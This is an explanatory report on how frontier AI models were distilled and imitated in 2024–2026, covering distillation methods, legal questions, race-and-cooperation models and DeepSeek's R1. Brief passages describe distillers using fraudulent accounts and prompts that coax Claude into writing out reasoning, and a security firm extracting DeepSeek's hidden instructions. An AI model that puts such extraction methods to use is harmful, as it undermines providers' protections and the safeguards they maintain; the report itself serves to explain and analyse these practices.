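# Rapid imitation and distillation of frontier AI models, 2024–2026, and what it shows about leakage and cooperation

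## What is distillation, and how else do a model's abilities reach rivals?

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They can also use it on a competitor's model, and between 2024 and 2026 this practice caused a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies that later involved both governments. In those years, developers who trailed the frontier models, the most capable general models of their date, repeatedly came within months of the leaders, chiefly the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Distilling a competitor's model is one form of leakage, which means any way a developer's capabilities or methods reach a rival, with or without permission.

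A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, sometimes under licence conditions. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive text.

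### From probabilities to text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked at Google on image and speech recognition, where the most accurate systems were often too slow to serve to many users, and they wanted a small model that would generalise the way a large one does. They started from the idea that a classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and that the probabilities of the wrong labels also carry information. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but much less likely still to mistake it for a carrot.

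The classifier computes a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities by this rule:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, so a student can learn little from the two wrong labels. At T = 5 they become 70%, 21% and 9%. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match these "soft targets" at the raised temperature, then set T back to 1 for use. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained normally, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After one adjustment to its bias against that digit, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in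 the test, because the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits had conveyed a lot about what a 3 looks like.

An API normally gives a customer none of this. A language model writes by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then picking one, and the customer sees only the pick. So distillation of a competitor's model has to work from text alone. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, set out the usual form. The distiller sends queries q_1 to q_n to the teacher, keeps the responses r_1 to r_n, and adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity small:

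L = − Σ_i Σ_t log P(token t of r_i | q_i, earlier tokens of r_i)

L is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Training the student to reduce L is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the examples, and the distiller doesn't need to know the teacher's design.

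### The steps in practice

Distillation begins with choosing prompts, which is often the hardest part, according to the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert in *How distillation is used today* (2026). He says a fine-tuning set usually contains around a million prompts with high-quality answers. The choice of prompts determines which skills the model being trained learns. A developer moving into a new field, such as research-level physics, would collect problems from that field and have a stronger model answer them.

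Next the distiller collects the answers and discards many of them. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or coding, a common method is to sample several attempts and keep those that pass. A model can also filter out duplicates and answers with subtle errors. Fine-tuning the student on what remains gives it initial competence in the new field.

The student then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems itself and training rewards the attempts that succeed. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that the two stages complement each other, because a student that has learned from good examples solves more of the practice problems and so has more successes to learn from. The teacher can also grade attempts that no simple program can check. Lambert doubts that this matters much when the teacher is a top model, since such grading is messy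 and using a top model for it is prohibitively expensive. He describes the fine-tuned student as only the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and doing heavy reinforcement learning. The strongest available model is often not the best teacher. Teams that build fully open models have struggled to improve their students by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model has sometimes worked better.

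### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Many recent models write out a long step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*, Florian Tramèr, who studies machine-learning security at ETH Zurich, compares training material with traces to a mathematics book with worked solutions, and material without them to a book with only the final answers. The formula above supports this comparison because each token of a trace adds a term to the sum. A worked solution therefore corrects the student at each step, while a bare answer corrects it once or twice.

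Ma and colleagues measured the difference by training small open-weight students on mathematics problems, using either a teacher's full traces or only its final answers. The best student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 74.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on traces, and 6.1% after training on answers alone. On the harder MATH set, it scored 44.2% and 10.4%. These students were tiny by frontier standards, and training on answers alone probably also taught them to skip the working, so a large student that already reasons well might show a smaller gap.

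Many American developers hide their models' traces for this reason, and distillers have looked for ways around that. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This text need not match the hidden trace, but a student model can still train on it. Lambert holds that the useful fine-tuning data comes from extracting the actual reasoning tokens from the API, against its intended use, and that the data would be very hard to train on without them.

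### Five routes to a rival

Distilling a competitor's model is only one way to catch up with it. The table sets it beside four others.

| Route | What reaches the rival | What stays behind | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation through an API | Skills on the tasks prompted | Weights, design, training methods | Lawful with permission; against the provider's terms, a breach of contract; possibly computer fraud if the distiller evades a block |
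| Published weights | The whole working model | Training data and methods, unless also published | Lawful within the licence |
| Published or rediscovered methods | The idea | Data, chips, engineering experience | Lawful, patents aside |
| Staff who move | Know-how and research ideas | Weights, data, documents | Changing jobs is lawful; disclosing secrets can be a breach of contract or a crime |
| Theft | Whatever the thief can reach | Depends on the haul | A crime |

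The best-known example of distillation through an API dates from 23 February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even at that scale, distillation cannot copy an entire model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described it as a way to speed up or skip parts of training, with the student's developer still having to do the rest. Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and is a former OpenAI board member. Anthropic adds that the teacher's safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons, are unlikely to survive the transfer. This is plausible because a distiller chooses what to copy, but Anthropic offered it as a prediction and reported no test.

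Published weights pass on far more. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released small reasoning models built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from its competitor Alibaba. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the Qwen models on the outputs of its own large model, DeepSeek-R1. Ma and colleagues used one of the resulting models as their teacher. Weights can also get out by accident. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked online, and Stanford researchers soon built a model called Alpaca. The mailing-list post *Phrase Of The Week* recounts this episode from Ars Technica.

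Rivals can learn methods from published research. Distillation itself is an example: Google's researchers published a description of it in March 2015, and Google's competitors now use it on one another's models. A rival may also work out an unpublished method independently, which trade-secret law does not forbid.

Ideas also reach rivals when researchers change jobs. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, would be chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Such hires are legal and common, and nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor are unenforceable in California, where most of these companies are based. The most valuable secrets may also be very short, which makes them hard for the former employer to protect. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret, such as a training technique, can fit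 into a single sentence, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads between companies and countries.

Any of these assets can be stolen. Toner lists the case of Linwei Ding and two breaches. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data. None of the three cases involved a frontier model's weights, which she ranks as the most important thing for a frontier AI company to protect. A thief who had the weights would have the model's abilities without needing the research team or the months of training.

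### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at one Chinese company and founding another, and he promised potential investors an AI supercomputer copied and adapted from Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. They covered Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A rival also needs an advanced factory to make the chips, which limits how much such designs help. Toner notes that one Taiwanese company,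 TSMC, runs the great majority of these factories.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, which the espionage charge requires. He upheld the theft counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered restitution of nearly $190,000, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison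 for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### Breach of terms or theft?

Unlike Ding, who took files that Google had never offered to anyone, a distiller collects text that the teacher's owner sells, and American law treats the two very differently. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster Flash versions, and OpenAI has offered customers tools for distilling its models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, testified in court in 2026 that AI companies generally distil one another's models. According to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie,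 2026), three US security agencies called the technique legitimate and useful even in their joint warning against Chinese distillers in September 2026.

Distillation can be unlawful because of how the distiller gets access. Providers' terms typically forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and a customer who does so breaches the contract. The provider can close the account or sue, but this kind of breach is not a crime. Copyright gives providers little extra protection. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law, and Sokhansanj points out that US copyright protects human authorship, which a model's output usually lacks.

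Distillers who use fraudulent accounts face a greater risk of criminal liability. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally does not apply to customers who only break the terms of service, and the Supreme Court narrowed it further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Sokhansanj argues that it could still apply to a distiller who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut them off. Courts have upheld convictions of people who used other people's credentials to get past a public website's login. However, a criminal case against a developer in China would be hard to enforce.

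Lawyers disagree most about trade secrets. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* lays out one theory, that the secret is everything the model has learned at great expense. The owner releases it only through controlled access, and mass querying extracts it. Sokhansanj replies that information available to anyone with an account is no secret. He concedes that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning traces, but sees no evidence that they do. Lambert believes that distillers do get such reasoning through the API. If he is right, the claim of theft is stronger than Sokhansanj allows, at least where the provider took reasonable care to keep the traces hidden.

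## Why might easy copying lead rivals to cooperate, and why might it not?

American law offers a developer little help against a copier in another country, so the leading developers have to plan for rivals who will soon match much of what they build. They could try to agree with those rivals to slow down. The argument from mutual vulnerability gives a reason to expect this:

1. Developers race mainly for what they earn while they are ahead.
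2. The sooner rivals copy a lead, the less it earns.
3. Racing costs as much as before, in chips, staff and skipped safety work.
4. A developer that agrees to slow down therefore gives up less than it would if its leads lasted.
5. A disaster caused by a rushed model would hurt every developer, so each of them gains when the others slow down too.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, argued similarly in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are less likely to cut safety to be first if being first brings little advantage. They listed five conditions that help competitors cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses from not cooperating, little to lose if the others cheat, and little to gain from cheating. Fast copying improves the last two conditions, but it does nothing for trust and probably damages it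 when the copier uses fraudulent accounts.

### A worked example

Suppose developers A and B start with equally good models. A can spend 50 racing to build a better one, which earns it an extra 10 a month until B copies it. If copying takes m months, A's net gain from racing is 10m − 50. A gains 70 if copying takes twelve months, breaks even if it takes five, and loses 10 if it takes four.

At four months A would hold back even without an agreement. An agreement matters only if A also fears that B will race. So suppose that a developer who falls behind loses 15 a month, because customers and staff leave, and that if both race they stay level and have each spent 50. A's results are then:

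| | Copying takes 12 months | Copying takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | 70 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −50 | −50 |
| A holds back, B races | −180 | −60 |

If copying takes twelve months, A and B each do better by racing, no matter what the other does. Both end up at −50, when both holding back would have given them 0. An agreement to hold back would need outside enforcement, because whoever broke it would gain 70. If copying takes four months, each does best by matching the other. Neither gains by breaking an agreement to hold back, so each only needs to be confident that the other will keep it. Without that confidence, they may still both race, because a developer whose rival races loses 50 by racing and 60 by holding back.

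In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found the same two outcomes in a fuller model that does not include copying. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Of the two outcomes, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only mutual restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can persist. Some executives have described their own position similarly. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

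*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers the closest formal support for the argument. It models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early wins a larger share of a commercial prize, but a disaster at any company ruins all three. In Gan's illustrative numbers, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while companies under a common rule take 69 months. If every company immediately publishes its findings, all three slow to the 69-month pace without any agreement. They slow down because none can get ahead and because each company's research advances everyone's models, so each bears the full danger that its own research adds.

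The 18-month figure is an assumption from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest to reproduce it. Gan also notes that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals benefit from what the companies do publish. Distillation is even further from the ideal because it passes on only some skills, and only after a delay.

### A close follower can make the leader hurry

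The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected closer competition to make cooperation harder. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argued that sharing code and methods would narrow the gap between developers and so take away the leader's option of pausing. If a system needed six more months of safety work after it was otherwise finished, a leader with a close rival might have to skip that work or lose the lead to a less careful developer. The more developers there are near the frontier, the harder it is for all of them to agree.

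The mechanism comes from an earlier model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

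Suppose that all capabilities are public and the best team leads by Δ. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team stops trying when these are equal, which gives the leader's safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

s = Δ / e

If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Copying would shrink the lead. It might also lower enmity, since losing matters less to a team that can soon copy the winner. If both fell in proportion, the danger would stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, so their result shows only the harmful effect.

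They also assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

P(i wins) = exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j))

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. Danger generally rises with m, because cutting corners then improves the odds of winning more. Two states cut safety sharply if they learn they are close, and compete less if they learn they are far apart. The historical example is the Space Race, in which President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite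 four months later. The researchers picked this and three other cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

A small change to the worked example has the same effect. Suppose A can buy a smaller improvement for 20 instead of 50 and still earns 10 a month until B copies it. If B takes four months to copy it, A makes a net gain of 20, and it can repeat this three times a year. Copying then replaces one big race with several small ones. Askell and colleagues likewise warned that AI development might be a perpetual race in which small gaps still push companies to hurry.

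A leader can pause more safely when its rival mostly copies than when the rival does strong research of its own, according to the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). The follower in this model advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so copying contributes less as the gap closes. The main case is based on a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. For both figures to hold, 81% of the follower's initial progress has to come from the leader. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch a stopped leader in 4.4 months.

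Copying may also make a follower less likely to take risks with safety, because it gives the follower another way to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made unsafe choices more attractive, and the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of those choices. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, which may be a poor guide to how companies behave.

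### A follower that copies cheaply has little reason to agree

Copying is often one-sided. Suppose B waits four months for A's model, spends 5 on distilling it and earns 6 a month from the copy for the other eight months of the year. B makes a profit of 43 without racing. If A agrees to hold back, B has nothing new to copy and loses the 43, so it would rather A kept racing. B has a motive to agree only if it fears a disaster, expects to lose its access, or hopes to lead one day and would then be copied itself.

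The leader could offer the follower a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states falls within certain ranges. Leakage weakens the leader's bargaining position because the follower already gets some of what the leader would offer.

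Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, examine the leader's other options in what they believe is the first economic model of distillation. The copier buys n tokens of the leader's output at the market price and ends up with a model of quality

g(n) = q_max − k / n^t

where k and t are positive constants, t is below 1, and q_max is lower than the leader's own quality. Each extra token helps less than the one before, and the copier never draws level. If the leader can detect copying reliably, a large enough penalty always deters it, but the leader can then charge users monopoly prices. If it cannot, it can distil its own model into a cheaper one and may drive the copier out of the market. Users do better under this second remedy because some competition survives. Both remedies protect the leader's income without requiring anyone to slow down. Sen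 and colleagues do not model an agreement between the two firms.

A leader might also respond to copying by spending less on research. Bostrom thought this possible but uncertain, because copying takes time, which gives the originator a brief monopoly. Such a slowdown would be one company's business decision and would not involve cooperation.

### The leader can hide its work instead

A can try to slow copying by hiding its model's reasoning traces, releasing the model later or reserving it for its own staff. If this brings the copying time back to twelve months and costs A 30 in lost sales, A gains 120 − 50 − 30 = 40 from racing, so it again has a reason to race.

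Secrecy also makes an agreement harder to keep. In one model by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result. At middling risk, the firms continue to hold back only if this delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm that cheats can build too large a lead before its rival notices. The outcome is worse in their other model, where firms can stop development for good. If news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly, both firms may keep going until disaster strikes.

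Checking on a rival can also become harder with time. In Gan's model of a pause, computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still, so the later a country breaks the agreement, the faster it can advance. In one numerical example, the agreement can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

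Other models of AI races suggest that secrecy can be safer. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states that knew each other's capabilities ran less risk than states that knew only their own, except in highly decisive races. In both models, competitors choose a safety level once, and knowing that a rival is close tempts them to lower it. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because the firms in their model watch each other over time, and each holds back because it can see the other doing so. Secrecy about an AI system's capability may therefore make a race safer, even though secrecy about whether a company is keeping its promises would wreck an agreement.

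### A short lead may still decide everything

The argument from mutual vulnerability assumes that rivals will eventually copy any lead. But a developer may believe that whoever takes the last step, perhaps by building an AI that rapidly improves itself, would gain a permanent advantage. Suppose this advantage is worth 1,000 and a four-month lead has a 1% chance of producing it. That chance adds 10 to the value of racing, which cancels the loss of 10. A 10% chance would add 100, for a net gain of 90. Copying would have to become almost instant to change that calculation.

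The prospect of a shared disaster may not restrain such a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage and the players race however large the possible catastrophe is. A developer that expects its rival to take the risk anyway cannot avoid the disaster by holding back, and would give up the chance to gain the winner's advantage. The result depends heavily on how large that advantage is. In 2019 Askell and colleagues called the case for a definite finishing line speculative, but noted that very rapid progress would tend to widen the gaps between companies. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a leader could pull away faster than its rivals can copy.

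### How to classify the responses

"Cooperation" could mean several quite different responses. Companies whose models have been copied might share evidence about suspicious accounts with one another, but if this worked, copying would take longer and companies would gain more from racing. The argument from mutual vulnerability predicts an agreement that includes the copiers and limits each party's own conduct. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed, so it would not be enough.

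| Response | What would count | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination on pace | Rival developers or governments each accept a delay or extra safety work on condition that the others do too | One company slowing down alone, or a joint statement without commitments |
| Coordination against copying | Developers share evidence or jointly block copiers | Each company improving its own defences |
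| Secrecy | A developer withholds weights, methods, traces or models that it would otherwise have released | A delay caused by a technical or safety problem |
| Control | A government or provider restricts a rival's access to models, chips or know-how | A rule that applies to all customers for unrelated reasons |
| Racing | A developer speeds up or cuts safety work because a rival is close | Fast progress that the developer had already planned |

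*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach human-level general AI before others do. It notes that this gives a country reason to slow its competitors as well as to avoid restraining itself. A chip export ban may be part of racing, but the ban alone does not show that the country's own developers have sped up.

Copying can explain one of these responses only if the company had already discovered it or begun to fear it. Hiding reasoning traces hampers distillers in particular, so it is stronger evidence of a response to copying than a new data centre, which would be useful against any competitor. If developers that nobody had copied changed course at the same time, something else probably explains the change. Internal documents and sworn testimony are better evidence of motive than press statements, since a company that wants tighter export controls gains by blaming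 copiers.

The claim that copying causes racing requires evidence both that copying brought the rival closer and that this closeness made the leader hurry. A leader might hurry just as much if the rival had caught up through its own research, in which case copying would not be the cause.

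## How did DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months?

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had released the first version of o1, the first reasoning model, four months earlier. DeepSeek attributes R1's abilities to reinforcement learning, while OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Both could be true, because a developer can develop its own training method and still use a competitor's outputs to speed up the work.

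### Four months from o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Before each answer, the model wrote a long chain of thought, which OpenAI hid from users. On 20 November, DeepSeek put online R1-Lite-Preview, a preview of its own reasoning model. OpenAI released the full o1 in December, and DeepSeek followed with V3, a general model that doesn't reason at length, and then with R1.

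The table shows the scores DeepSeek and OpenAI reported. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Date | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 52.5% | 91.6% | 58.5% |
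| o1 | 17 December 2024 version | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek's preview model passed o1-preview in mathematics after ten weeks but was well behind it in science. With R1, DeepSeek reached the level of the unreleased o1, for which OpenAI had reported 74% on AIME in September, after about four months. Counting from the release of the version of o1 in the table gives only five weeks, which understates the lag.

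R1 did slightly worse than o1 on problems it could not have seen in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, against 80% for o1. R1 also trailed o1 on short factual questions (30% against 47%) and on a test of editing code (53% against 62%). In blind votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, however, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model four days after its release, once the site had adjusted for writing style.

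Other developers caught up quickly too. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, scored 50% on AIME. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several companies followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in a paper in January 2025 and added much more detail in the version that *Nature* published in September. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, which is V3 before any fine-tuning, and first trained it with reinforcement learning, without example solutions. It called the result R1-Zero. The training problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and had answers that a program could check.

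The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format. A method called GRPO then compared each attempt with the other 15:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and all use the right format. Each correct attempt then gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one A = −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The base model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can help.

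R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its reasoning became longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as it learned to check its work. But its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages, listed below with their results. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to everyday requests over those of a reference model.

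| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, which V3 and human annotators had made readable | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Applied reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
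| R1 | Applied reinforcement learning to reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

About 600,000 of the 800,000 samples were reasoning problems with correct solutions from an earlier stage of R1. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and some of them came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. If this account is accurate, R1-Zero came within two points of R1's AIME score without being fine-tuned on anyone's solutions.

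DeepSeek's earlier work supports the account. Its researchers published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Guo and colleagues also describe several failures. They tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and using a tree search like that of the Go program AlphaGo, but neither worked well at scale. Reinforcement learning on their smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful gain on AIME. These failures suggest that the team was searching for a method and didn't have OpenAI's, although we have only DeepSeek's account of them.

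### OpenAI's text in the training data

In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added any model's outputs.

This matters because reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes gets the right answer. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that if the correct answer is already among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses, training can move it to first place. V3-Base's guesses may have been good partly because its training data included solutions written by OpenAI's models. In that case, some of R1's success came from OpenAI, even if DeepSeek never queried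 an OpenAI model.

DeepSeek tested whether its method depended on o1's output by applying it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method therefore works on a model that was not trained on o1's output. However, the web already held plenty of text from older OpenAI models by August 2024, so the training data may have included some of it. The model's 22.3% on AIME 2024 is also far below R1's 79.8%.

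Outsiders soon obtained similar results. Within a week of R1's release, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using only 8,000 problems and their final answers. The model's score rose from 52.4% to 77.2% on MATH-500 and from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2024, although the AIME gain amounts to only five of the test's 30 problems.

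### How much a student can learn from R1

DeepSeek also tested distillation using its own model, R1, as the teacher. It fine-tuned six open-weight models, four Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, on R1's 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained another copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
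|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
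| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation, while the same base model scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A follower with access to a strong model's reasoning can therefore save a great deal of work. The students still scored below R1 on every test, the smallest by a wide margin. The 32-billion-parameter student also uses nearly as many parameters for each token as R1, which has 671 billion but uses only 37 billion at a time.

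A team led by Stanford researchers showed in early 2025 that far fewer examples can produce a large gain. They collected 1,000 difficult questions, had a Google Gemini reasoning model answer them, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on its reasoning and answers. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The new model, s1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, up from 26.7% before fine-tuning, and 56.7% when the researchers made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. It beat o1-preview but scored well below the student model trained on 800 times as many examples, which came from R1. The examples probably taught s1 to work at length with what it already knew, since a thousand are too few to teach much new mathematics.

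The student models in these experiments all trained on full reasoning traces. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek would probably have had to extract it to gain as much from o1.

### What OpenAI, Microsoft and US agencies allege

Some early evidence came from DeepSeek's models. According to iAfrica, V3 appeared to identify itself as ChatGPT in December 2024. After R1's release, the security company Wallarm got DeepSeek's system to reveal its hidden instructions and saw signs of knowledge from OpenAI's models, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. Neither finding proves much. A model trained on many web pages containing ChatGPT's answers may call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never used OpenAI's API.

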